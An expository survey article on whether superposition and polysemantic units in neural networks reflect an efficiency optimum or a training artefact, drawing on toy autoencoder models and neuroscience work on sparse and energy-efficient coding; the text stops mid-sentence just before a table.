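# Whether superposition in neural networks is an efficiency optimum or a training artefact

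## What superposition is and what the two explanations claim

In superposition, an artificial neural network stores several properties of an input along overlapping directions in one layer, in a way that still allows each property to be read back. This usually happens when the network represents more properties than the layer has dimensions. Researchers proposed superposition to explain why many individual units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a unit near the output of ResNet50, an image classifier, that responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and to pictures of wild boars.

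One explanation for this sharing is that it is the best use of a limited layer when the properties being represented are rarely present. The other is that it is left over from the random initial weights and the training procedure, and that a network could do just as well without it. The difference matters to anyone trying to work out what a network computes, because a wider layer should remove sharing caused by a lack of neurons but might do little about sharing caused by the initial weights and training.

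### Layers, units and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of m numbers, called units or neurons, where m is the layer's width. To compute the next layer, the network multiplies this list by a matrix of adjustable weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The optimiser is the rule that computes the steps. A regulariser is a penalty added to the loss, for example on large weights.

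A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". There are d features, and each has a value on every input, which is zero when the feature is absent. No definition of a feature is universally accepted. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) treats features as the parts of a representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which set the terms of the current debate, considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

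A selective, or "monosemantic", unit responds to one feature, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity, which predates the term, to Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 work and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing mixed selectivity.

Whether a unit is polysemantic depends on whether the concepts it responds to are unrelated. A unit in a language model that responds to text about both lenders and riversides may look as though it combines two concepts when it actually responds to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two possibilities by comparing pairs with the same word and different meanings against pairs with different words and the same meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the shared word produced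 more overlap than the shared meaning. Some of the units classed as polysemantic by standard measures therefore respond to a single feature that the investigator didn't consider.

### Directions, interference and readouts

A layer with m units is a space with m dimensions, and the current state of the layer is a point in it. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has a direction in this space and that the layer adds up the directions of whatever features are present:

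h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the layer's activity, fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. A readout, or decoder, is a map that recovers the feature values from h. The simplest readout for feature i takes the inner product of h with wᵢ. If wᵢ has length 1, the result is fᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ over every other feature j. The interference is zero when the other directions are at right angles to wᵢ, or when every feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ is absent from the input.

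A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. If d is greater than m, some directions must overlap, and the set of directions is overcomplete: there are more feature directions than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turned this picture into a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

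- every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, so that their inner product is not zero; and
- a single readout recovers every feature in the set, leaving at most a small agreed fraction ε of its variance unexplained.

Representing three features in two dimensions illustrates both conditions. In this example, the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −½. The readout takes the inner product with each direction and then applies a ReLU. When only the first feature is present, with value 1, the inner products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the recovery is exact. When two features are present with equal value, the readout returns half the value of each. When all three are present with equal value, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are zero, so no readout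 can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

Whether these three features are in superposition depends on how often they occur together. If each is present with a small probability p, the bad cases are rare and the second condition holds. Inputs are called "sparse" when p is low. Activation sparsity is instead the fraction of a layer's units that are inactive on a given input, so a layer can have sparse features even when many of its units are active.

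Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear readout is enough to recover the features, and non-linear if recovery needs a non-linearity such as the ReLU.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

A layer with two units can represent two features by giving each its own unit, with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Each unit then responds to only one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. The first unit now holds (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second holds (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both are polysemantic. The inner product of w₁ and w₂ is still zero, so a readout along w₁ still returns exactly f₁, and rotating back restores the original layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this case to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. A change of axes can change which features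 a unit responds to, but it doesn't change the overlap between features.

A measure from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, makes the same separation in numbers. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. It gives the fraction of a dimension that the layer spends on that feature, and the total over all features cannot exceed m. The two rotated features have capacity 1 each. The three features at 120 degrees have 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ each, which uses up the two dimensions exactly. Rotation changes none of these values.

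Lawrence Chan wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) after noticing that researchers and grantmakers used the two terms interchangeably. Superposition is a hypothesis about why people observe polysemantic units. It claims that features correspond to directions and that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Either claim could be false even though the units are polysemantic.

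Chan's criterion, which counts features, is stricter than the two conditions above. Prieto and colleagues state their definition for layers with fewer dimensions than features, but neither condition depends on the number of either. Two features that lie in exactly opposite directions along one unit meet both conditions if they rarely occur together, even when a neighbouring unit is unused. The looser definition is the useful one for asking whether superposition is an optimum or an artefact, because the stricter one assumes a shortage of dimensions.

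### Three origins of a polysemantic unit

The first possible origin is too few dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has units, and every feature has some direction, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the efficiency explanation, saying that a unit that fires for city names, date formats and programming tokens "is not necessarily a training failure" and may reflect a good way to encode features in limited space.

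The second explanation is chance in training. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed that two features can end up on one unit because the random starting weights happened to favour that unit for both, even when there are enough units for every feature. Bereska and Gavves list a related possibility, in which noise during training spreads each feature redundantly over several units. This is harder to classify as an optimum or an artefact, because a redundant code may be the best code for a noisy layer.

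The third origin is a layer in which nothing aligns the features with the units, as in the rotation example. If a layer applies no function to its units one by one, one can rotate its activity and undo the rotation in the next set of weights. The network's outputs stay the same but the layer's units are entirely different, so there is no reason to expect a single unit to mean anything. A layer has a privileged basis when something singles out the units, such as a ReLU, a penalty on each unit's activity or a feature of the optimiser. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable, but add that it doesn't guarantee that the unit is.

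In practice, the two kinds of layer are less clearly separated. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. No nonlinearity acts on its coordinates separately, so its axes should be arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reported that they are not, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the actual axes of 12 language models with random rotations of them. When matched one by one with the axes of another model, the actual axes had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the rotated ones. The difference was small, but it appeared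 in every pair of models and, in a separate comparison across training, grew as training went on. The best possible rotation did far better than either, so the axes of the residual stream carry a little meaning, but most of the structure does not lie along them.

Chan adds some cases that fit none of the three neatly. A small ReLU network that has to multiply two numbers x and y can approximate (x + y)² and (x − y)² and take the difference. Its units respond to both inputs because the computation uses x + y and x − y. One could say that x + y was the real feature and the observer was looking for the wrong features. Networks might also represent some features non-linearly, or memorise data in a form that has no meaningful features. Chan thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of the polysemantic units in real models, and admits to having no concrete demonstration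 of the alternatives in those models. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each origin contributes in a trained model.

### What "optimum" and "artefact" have to mean

Calling a code efficient means little without specifying the objective, the constraints and the inputs. Neuroscientists have long debated what makes a code optimal, and *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* opens with the questions "Optimal in what sense? Subject to what specific constraints?" *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, also from neuroscience, shows why the inputs matter. In divisive normalization, the pooled activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response. This transmits the most information only if the stimuli follow a particular family of distributions, and even then other codes can do equally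 well.

An efficiency optimum is a representation with the lowest loss or cost for a stated objective, resource limit and input distribution. Scherlis and colleagues specify all three: they minimise squared error on a small regression task, with total capacity limited to the number of dimensions and with inputs that vary independently. Shi and colleagues offer a test that fits this definition. They compare the code in question with the best code of the same width that has no overlap, giving each its best readout from an agreed class. Overlap is beneficial if the code in question has the lower error.

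A training artefact is a property that comes from the initialisation, the optimiser or the regulariser, and that an equally good or better solution would lack. To show that a property is an artefact, one therefore has to exhibit, or at least argue for, a solution that lacks it and does no worse. Showing that chance decided where a feature went is not enough.

Whether sharing a unit is optimal depends on which features are useful and whether they occur together. Suppose a layer has two units with a ReLU readout, and two features never occur together. One solution gives each feature its own unit. Another puts both features on the first unit with opposite signs and leaves the second unit idle. Both solutions have zero error, so both are optimal. If a third feature becomes useful, the shared solution is better because it has a free unit for that feature. If there is no third feature but the first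 two sometimes occur together, the shared solution is worse because it makes mistakes on those inputs.

In the tied version, both explanations can hold at once. The shared code is an efficiency optimum, but because the selective code is just as good, the shared code is also a training artefact if the starting weights led to it. Lecomte and colleagues present their chance mechanism as compatible with the older explanation. Both can also apply within one network, where a shortage forces some features to share and chance determines which ones.

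*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that an optimiser can determine properties of a trained network that the loss does not. In a transformer's attention layers, the loss depends on two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both together leaves the loss unchanged. Singh trained copies of a network that initially differed only by such a rotation. The copies remained the same function under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%. The experiment concerns weights and does not directly test polysemantic units.

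### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from efficiency to polysemantic units runs as follows.

1. Features are sparse: each is present on a small share of inputs.
2. Units are scarce: the task rewards representing more features than the layer has units.
3. Interference is cheap: the errors from overlap cost less than leaving features out.
4. Training finds the best code under these conditions.
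5. Therefore the units of trained networks are polysemantic.

It would count against premise 1 if the features of real layers were present on a large share of inputs or occurred together in large groups. Some models state the requirement in terms of kurtosis, K, the fourth moment of a centred variable divided by its squared variance. K is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for variables with rare large values, so in those models a K of 3 or less would count against the premise. This is hard to test because the usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, is designed to find sparse features. It is a wider network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Shi and colleagues point out that it can return a reconstruction even when the real features violate its assumptions, so its sparse output is weak evidence that the features were sparse.

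Polysemantic units in a layer with spare capacity would count against premise 2, as would units that stay polysemantic as the layer grows well past the number of features. The fact that the world contains millions of properties is not enough to establish the premise. Chan imagines a layer of width 10,000 in an environment with 10 million features, and notes that the network may need only ten of them. The premise also assumes that units are the scarce resource, but a network or a brain might instead be short of energy, precision or weights.

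Premise 3 fails if a code without overlap achieves a lower loss at the same width. It can also hold for a reason other than sparsity. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of words that occur together in stretches of text, and found that overlap between correlated features can improve recovery. For example, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". In such cases features share directions because they occur together, rather than because they are rare.

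The two explanations disagree about premise 4. A selective solution with equal or lower loss at the same width, which training could have reached but did not, would count against it. So would runs that differ only in their random start and reach the same loss with very different amounts of sharing, at least against the idea that the optimum determines the amount of sharing. Chan considers low-loss but suboptimal solutions one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Chan's reason is that when features are sparse, two features that share a unit are rarely active at the same time, so the pressure to separate them is weak, and gradient noise or a regulariser can overwhelm it. Sparsity therefore means that sharing adds little loss, but also that accidental sharing is hard to undo, so a finding that sparser inputs go with more polysemantic units fits both explanations.

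The conclusion would not follow if a layer could satisfy the first four premises and still have selective units. The units cannot all be selective, because m units with one feature each can carry at most m features, but the sharing could be confined to a few units or spread across nearly all of them. Observing polysemantic units, however many there are, does not confirm the premises, because a rotated basis or an unlucky initialization also produces them.

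## Sparse and energy-efficient codes in neuroscience

The argument that a limited layer should share its units is related to older arguments in neuroscience. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical impulses, called action potentials or spikes. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked which patterns of spikes carry the most information for a given number of neurons or amount of energy. Their results suggest why a brain might keep only a few neurons active at a time, which is different from having each neuron serve several features.

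### Barlow's redundancy reduction

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to make them less redundant while losing little information. In Barlow's simplified model, a nerve fibre either carries an impulse in a short time slot or doesn't. If it carries one with probability p, the slot can hold at most

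H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. H(p) is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The capacity of a nerve pathway is H(p) times the number of fibres times the number of slots per second, and redundancy is the fraction of that capacity that the messages leave unused. A code that carries the same information with fewer fibres or fewer impulses is therefore less redundant.

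Barlow assumed efficiency for methodological reasons. If the nervous system proved inefficient in a particular way, his hypothesis could easily accommodate this, but if it proved more efficient than supposed, the whole approach might be undermined. He also mentioned that sensory relays might be accidents of embryological or evolutionary development, the biological counterpart of a training artefact. He set this possibility aside as "uninteresting" but recommended keeping it in mind.

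Barlow later suggested, in *Single Units and Sensation*, that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. This goal differs from using few fibres, because a small number of fibres carries the most information when each is active about half the time, while a code with few active neurons needs many neurons that are mostly silent.

The anatomy fits the second goal better. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, but the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process their signals, has about a billion neurons. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that the original hypothesis had overemphasised compression and using few neurons. V1 might still have had a low capacity if most of its neurons hardly ever fired, but Barlow found no convincing evidence that they were so inactive.

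### Sparse coding of natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned the idea of few active neurons into a learning algorithm. They described a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ, called basis functions, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. One can think of aᵢ as the activity of unit i. The algorithm minimises

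cost = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets its weight and σ its scale. S is a function that favours a few large coefficients over many small ones, such as S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, this S sums to log 5 (about 1.6) for coefficients of 2 and 0, and to 2 log 3 (about 2.2) for two coefficients of √2, which have the same sum of squares.

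For each patch, the algorithm first finds the coefficients that minimise the objective function, holding the basis functions fixed. It then adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the average error over many patches. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions, starting from random values, on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings. After about 400,000 patches, most of the basis functions looked like short pieces of edge, each with a particular orientation and scale and confined to a small part of the patch. V1 neurons called simple cells respond to such patterns. Principal components analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, instead produced patterns spread across the whole patch.

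The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20 after training, compared with 7.0 for the random basis functions. Part of the sparsity came from the method, because the penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero whatever the basis functions are, and even the random ones gave a kurtosis well above that of a Gaussian. The increase after training is better evidence that natural images have sparse structure. So is a test on artificial images, in which the algorithm recovered the sparse components used to build them, even when those components overlapped.

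*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The basis functions in such a code must overlap, so several partly match any edge. The sparsity penalty makes them compete, and only those needed to represent the edge stay active. Each unit is therefore more selective than if it only measured how well its own pattern matched the image.

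### The most economical firing probability

The sparsity penalty charges for activity without saying what the activity costs. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, brought in energy directly and compared the cost of firing with the cost of staying silent. Consider a unit that costs 1 in a time slot when silent and r when active, and that fires with probability p. This p is a property of the unit and need not equal the probability that any feature is present. The average energy per slot is

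E(p) = (1 − p) + rp = 1 + (r − 1)p

and the most economical code has the highest H(p)/E(p), the number of bits per unit of energy. At the maximum the derivative of this ratio is zero, which requires H′E = HE′. Since H′ = log₂((1 − p)/p) and E′ = r − 1, the condition is

log₂((1 − p)/p) · (1 + (r − 1)p) = (r − 1) H(p)

Writing out H(p) and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

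p = (1 − p)ʳ

If firing costs no more than silence, the best unit fires half the time. As firing becomes more expensive, the best p falls, and each unit carries less information. A message of 100 bits, spread over independent units, then needs more of them:

| Cost of firing, r | Best p | Bits per unit | Units needed | Energy used | Energy used by 100 units at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
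| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 155 | 385 | 550 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 473 | 2,039 | 5,050 |

At r = 100, the economical code has almost five times as many units but uses 60% less energy, because only about 16 of them are active at once instead of 50. This illustrates the claim in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* that the codes with the largest capacity are generally not the best once energy use is counted. If inactive units used no energy, the best p would approach zero and the number of units would grow without limit.

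In *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry generalised the result to any set of signals that use different amounts of energy. Without noise, a signal that uses energy Eⱼ should have probability e^(−βEⱼ), where β makes the probabilities sum to 1. Energies of 1 and r give the formula above.

They also limited the formula to cases where an animal can gather information at its own pace and wants as much as possible per unit of energy. An animal chasing prey may need information at a fixed rate, and for a binary unit that rate alone determines how often it must fire. A unit that has to deliver 1 bit in every time slot must fire in half of them, however much energy each spike uses.

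### What spikes and silence cost

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the energy used for signalling in rodents by adding up the ions that cross a neuron's membrane and the energy needed to pump them back. At an average of 4 spikes per second, they attributed 47% of signalling energy to action potentials, 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on the receiving neurons, and 13% to maintaining the resting potential, the voltage across the membrane of a silent cell. Each spike, including its effects at synapses, used about 1.6 times as much energy as keeping a neuron and its accompanying support cell at rest for a second. They concluded that an energy-efficient code would have at most about 15% of neurons active at the same time.

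Human neurons are larger and have more synapses. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the energy budget accordingly and compared it with the measured energy consumption of the human cortex, which was enough for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. A strong signal, taken to be 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, used more than 100 times as much energy as rest over the same period. At that ratio, Levy and Baxter's analysis gives a best fraction of active neurons of about 3%, but the available energy would not support even that across the whole cortex at once.

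Both estimates overstated the energy used by a spike because they relied on measurements from the squid giant axon, where about four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters the cell during a spike. Later measurements in mammalian cortical neurons found only 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used the new figure and reduced action potentials' share of the energy budget in the rodent cortex from 47% to 21%. Receptors on the receiving neurons accounted for 50% and resting potentials for 20%. On these figures, activity at 4 spikes per second uses about 4 times as much energy as rest, compared with 6.4 times in the original budget. The same correction would lower Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike by roughly a quarter. Spikes would still use a lot of energy, so the case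 for sparse activity would largely hold.

### More units or more features

Sparse coding and superposition are both "overcomplete", but an overcomplete sparse code has more units than its input has dimensions, whereas a layer in superposition typically has more features than units. In the sparse code, few units are active at once and each is fairly selective.

In Olshausen and Field's model, an image is a sum of overlapping patterns, just as the activity of a layer in superposition is a sum of overlapping feature directions. The algorithm works out which patterns are present, and each unit then holds the coefficient of one pattern. The layer therefore corresponds to the image, and the sparse code corresponds to the list of feature values that a readout recovers from the layer. Shi and colleagues make this connection when they describe sparse coding as the study of how to recover a sparse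 list of values from fewer measurements than the list has entries. So evidence that the brain uses an overcomplete sparse code is not evidence that its neurons are in superposition.

Whether shared or selective units use less energy depends on how much energy silent units use. Attwell and Laughlin considered a group of neurons that must represent 100 conditions, only one of which occurs at a time. Each neuron uses energy R at rest and an additional A when active. With one active neuron per condition, the group needs 100 neurons. With two, it needs 15, because there are 105 ways to choose two neurons from 15. With three, it needs 10. The following table gives the energy each code uses, in multiples of R.

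| Neurons active | Neurons in total | Average number of conditions per neuron | Energy if A = R | Energy if A = 6.4R | Energy if A = 100R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 106 | 200 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 28 | 215 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 13 | 29 | 310 |

The code with two active neurons puts the conditions in superposition. Their patterns overlap, but a readout can identify each condition exactly by adding the activity of that condition's two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. At the original estimate of A = 6.4R, this code uses the least energy of the three. Once A exceeds 85R, giving each condition its own neuron uses less. Polysemantic units are therefore more energy-efficient than selective ones unless silent neurons use little energy relative to active ones.

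A similar result holds for features that occur independently. No noiseless code can deliver more bits per unit of energy than Levy and Baxter's optimum. If every feature is present with exactly the optimal probability, giving each feature its own unit reaches that limit, so sharing units cannot save energy. With r = 100, the optimal probability is about 3.3%.

When features are rarer, sharing units among them can save energy, provided that silent units use enough energy to be worth removing. If 1,000 features are each present on 0.1% of inputs, dedicated units use about 1,100 units of energy, almost all of it while silent. The theoretical minimum is about 230, although reaching it might take an elaborate code.

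The optimal firing probability also does not determine what makes a unit fire. A unit might be active on 3.3% of inputs because it responds to one feature present on 3.3% of them, or because it responds to about 33 unrelated features, each present on 0.1%. Sparse activity alone therefore does not show whether neurons are selective. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not specify how the brain would assign messages to patterns of activity, and they note that most standard algorithms for doing so are biologically implausible.

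### Assumptions and objections

Silent neurons use less energy than active ones, but they still need energy to maintain their resting potentials. In Lennie's budget, resting potentials take 38% of the cortex's energy and spiking takes 13%, because nearly all neurons are silent nearly all the time. An additional neuron that never fired would use more than twice as much energy as the average neuron uses for spikes.

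Saving energy is unlikely to be the whole reason the cerebellum has so many granule cells. They outnumber its main output neurons by 274 to 1 and pass on their signals as a sparse code, but Howarth and colleagues estimate that they use 71% of their signalling energy to maintain the resting potential. On a smaller scale, Schreiber and colleagues (2002) found in a model of ion channels that the most efficient number of channels depended on the input statistics and on the ratio of the energy used for signalling to the fixed energy use.

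The derivation of the best firing probability also assumes that signals arrive without error. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) doubted that a distribution of firing rates that is optimal without noise would have any particular value with it. In a six-signal example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, enough confusion between neighbouring signals made the signal that used the least energy less common than the one that used the second least. Noise may also explain sparse activity without appealing to energy. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, obtained sparse, specialised units by adding noise to a network's training images. By contrast, Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, extended the energy argument to unreliable synapses and argued that their random failures can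 be part of an efficient design.

Sparse coding also assumes that a small number of nearly independent causes produces each image. The resemblance between the learned basis functions and simple cells is encouraging, but it doesn't single out this objective. Olshausen and Field themselves expected several related algorithms to produce similar results, and their model didn't explain other properties of V1 neurons, such as sensitivity to the direction of movement. In *V1 and information coding*, Zhaoping (2014) raises the more basic difficulty that efficient coding gives little reason for V1 to be as large as it is. Most of the redundancy in visual input lies in correlations between pairs of points, and the retina removes much of it before the signals reach V1.

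Barlow himself later objected that shared codes make it harder to learn from experience, because an animal has to estimate how often things happen. If one neuron responds only to a particular event, counting its responses is enough. If the event is represented by a pattern across neurons that also take part in many other patterns, other events distort the count. Correcting for the average error does not remove the added variance. In a simple model, reliably counting 1,000 different states took about 1,000 units, although 10 binary units are enough to tell the states apart. Overlap is harmless, or even useful, between states that call for the same response. For states that an animal needs to distinguish and learn about separately, selective neurons may be better even when a shared code would use less energy.

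## How input sparsity makes shared dimensions worthwhile

The energy budgets above penalise activity, whereas the usual argument for superposition in artificial networks assumes a limited number of dimensions and no penalty on activity. Under that assumption, overlap is worthwhile when features are rare, because leaving a feature out causes an error whenever it is present, while errors from overlap can be limited to cases where two features are present together.

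### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer holds a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, so the features point in opposite directions. The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| Input (f₁, f₂) | Probability | h | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
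| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Sharing a dimension gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing f₁ exactly and always reading f₂ as zero gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.1, these errors are 0.02 and 0.1 respectively. Sharing is better whenever 2p² < p, that is, for p below ½.

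This comparison slightly overstates the error of the code that drops a feature, because zero is not the best estimate of the missing value. Using the feature's mean, p, instead reduces the error to its variance, p(1 − p). Sharing a dimension then gives a lower error only if 2p² < p(1 − p), which lowers the break-even point to p = ⅓.

The shared code can also have a better readout. When h = 0, the features are either both off or both on, so the best estimate of each is the probability that they are both on:

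q = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With this estimate, the error of the shared code falls to 2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the ratio of the two errors, 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²). The denominator exceeds the numerator by (1 − 2p)², so when both codes have their best readout, the shared code's error is never larger, and the two errors are equal only at p = ½.

| p | Shared, simple readout | Shared, best readout | One dropped, read as 0 | One dropped, read as its mean |
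|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0198 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.152 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.222 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When p is at most ½, a ReLU can still give the best readout, using ReLU((1 − q)h + q) for f₁ and the same expression with −h in place of h for f₂. Above ½, the best readout requires a different function. Sharing a dimension is better there because a feature that is nearly always present is as predictable as one that is nearly always absent.

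The gain disappears if the readout is linear. The best linear readout of h recovers half the variance of each feature at every p, so the total error is p(1 − p), the same as for dropping one feature. Sparsity therefore makes overlap worthwhile only if the readout can also suppress interference on absent features.

An unrestricted readout would weaken the argument from sparsity. The code h = f₁ + 2f₂ takes a different value for each of the four inputs, so a lookup table could recover both features exactly at any p. Sparsity matters only because real readouts are simple or because a layer represents h with limited precision.

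### Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds shared codes. Their network compresses d features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The readout uses the same directions and adds a learned bias for each feature. Each input value xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and x′ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of xᵢ. A second network without the ReLU is the linear comparison.

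One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. The linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, followed by the more important ones. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

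The difference comes from how the two networks handle inputs with a single feature present, which dominate the loss when features are rare. On these inputs, the ReLU removes all negative interference, as in the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, although it shrinks the values of features that are present. The linear network can do neither, and it never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

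Each feature was either dropped, given its own dimension, or made to share one. To map these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied p from 1 down to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also calculated the loss of three candidate solutions: W = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and the opposite-direction code W = (1, −1). A map of which candidate had the lowest loss at each setting closely resembled the map of the trained networks, with a sharp boundary between sharing and not sharing.

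The boundary is easy to derive if one leaves out the bias. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I, no greater than 1. Dropping the second feature costs Ip/3, because ⅓ is the mean square of a value uniform between 0 and 1. In the opposite-direction code, errors occur only when both features are present. The readout of each is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, which has a mean square of ⅙. The cost is p²(1 + I)/6, so sharing wins when

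p < 2I / (1 + I)

Two equally important features should share a dimension at every p below 1. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only when p is below about 0.18.

Comparing candidates can miss a better solution. In a comment published alongside Elhage and colleagues' work, Tom McGrath derived the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. Many of the best weights resembled the three candidates, but when features were common and both were important, McGrath also found a "confused feature" regime in which both weights were close to 1/√2. The features then point in the same direction, and the readout returns the average of their values for both.

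For equally important features, averaging gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, whereas opposite directions give p²/3. With the weights fixed at these values, averaging has the lower loss once p exceeds 4/7. Its loss equals the variance of one feature, which is also the loss from dropping a feature and using a bias to supply its mean. A network with a bias can therefore match this loss by giving one feature the whole dimension, so the extra regime is partly due to the missing bias.

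### Geometric arrangements

Elhage and colleagues next gave 400 equally important features 30 dimensions to share. Over wide ranges of p, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed close to 1 or to ½. At ½, the features formed opposite pairs, with each pair at right angles to the others. The capacities of individual features, as defined earlier, also clustered at particular fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

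| Capacity | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| ¾ | Four features as a tetrahedron in three dimensions |
| ⅔ | Three features as a triangle in two dimensions |
| ½ | Two features as an opposite pair in one dimension |
| ⅖ | Five features as a pentagon in two dimensions |
| ⅜ | Eight features as a square antiprism in three dimensions |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of arranging mutually repelling points on a sphere. This is because, on inputs with one feature present, the loss penalises pairs of directions that are too close together. The arrangements also adjusted to differences between features. When one feature of a pentagon became more common, the others moved away from it. When it instead became rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy geometry was at least partly specific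 to their model.

Even in this model, the best shape depends on the distribution of feature values as well as on how rare the features are. Three features in two dimensions can form a triangle, or two of them can form an opposite pair while the third has its own dimension. With unit-length directions and no bias, neither arrangement makes an error when one feature is present. The difference comes from inputs with two features present, and when features are very rare these give the following errors:

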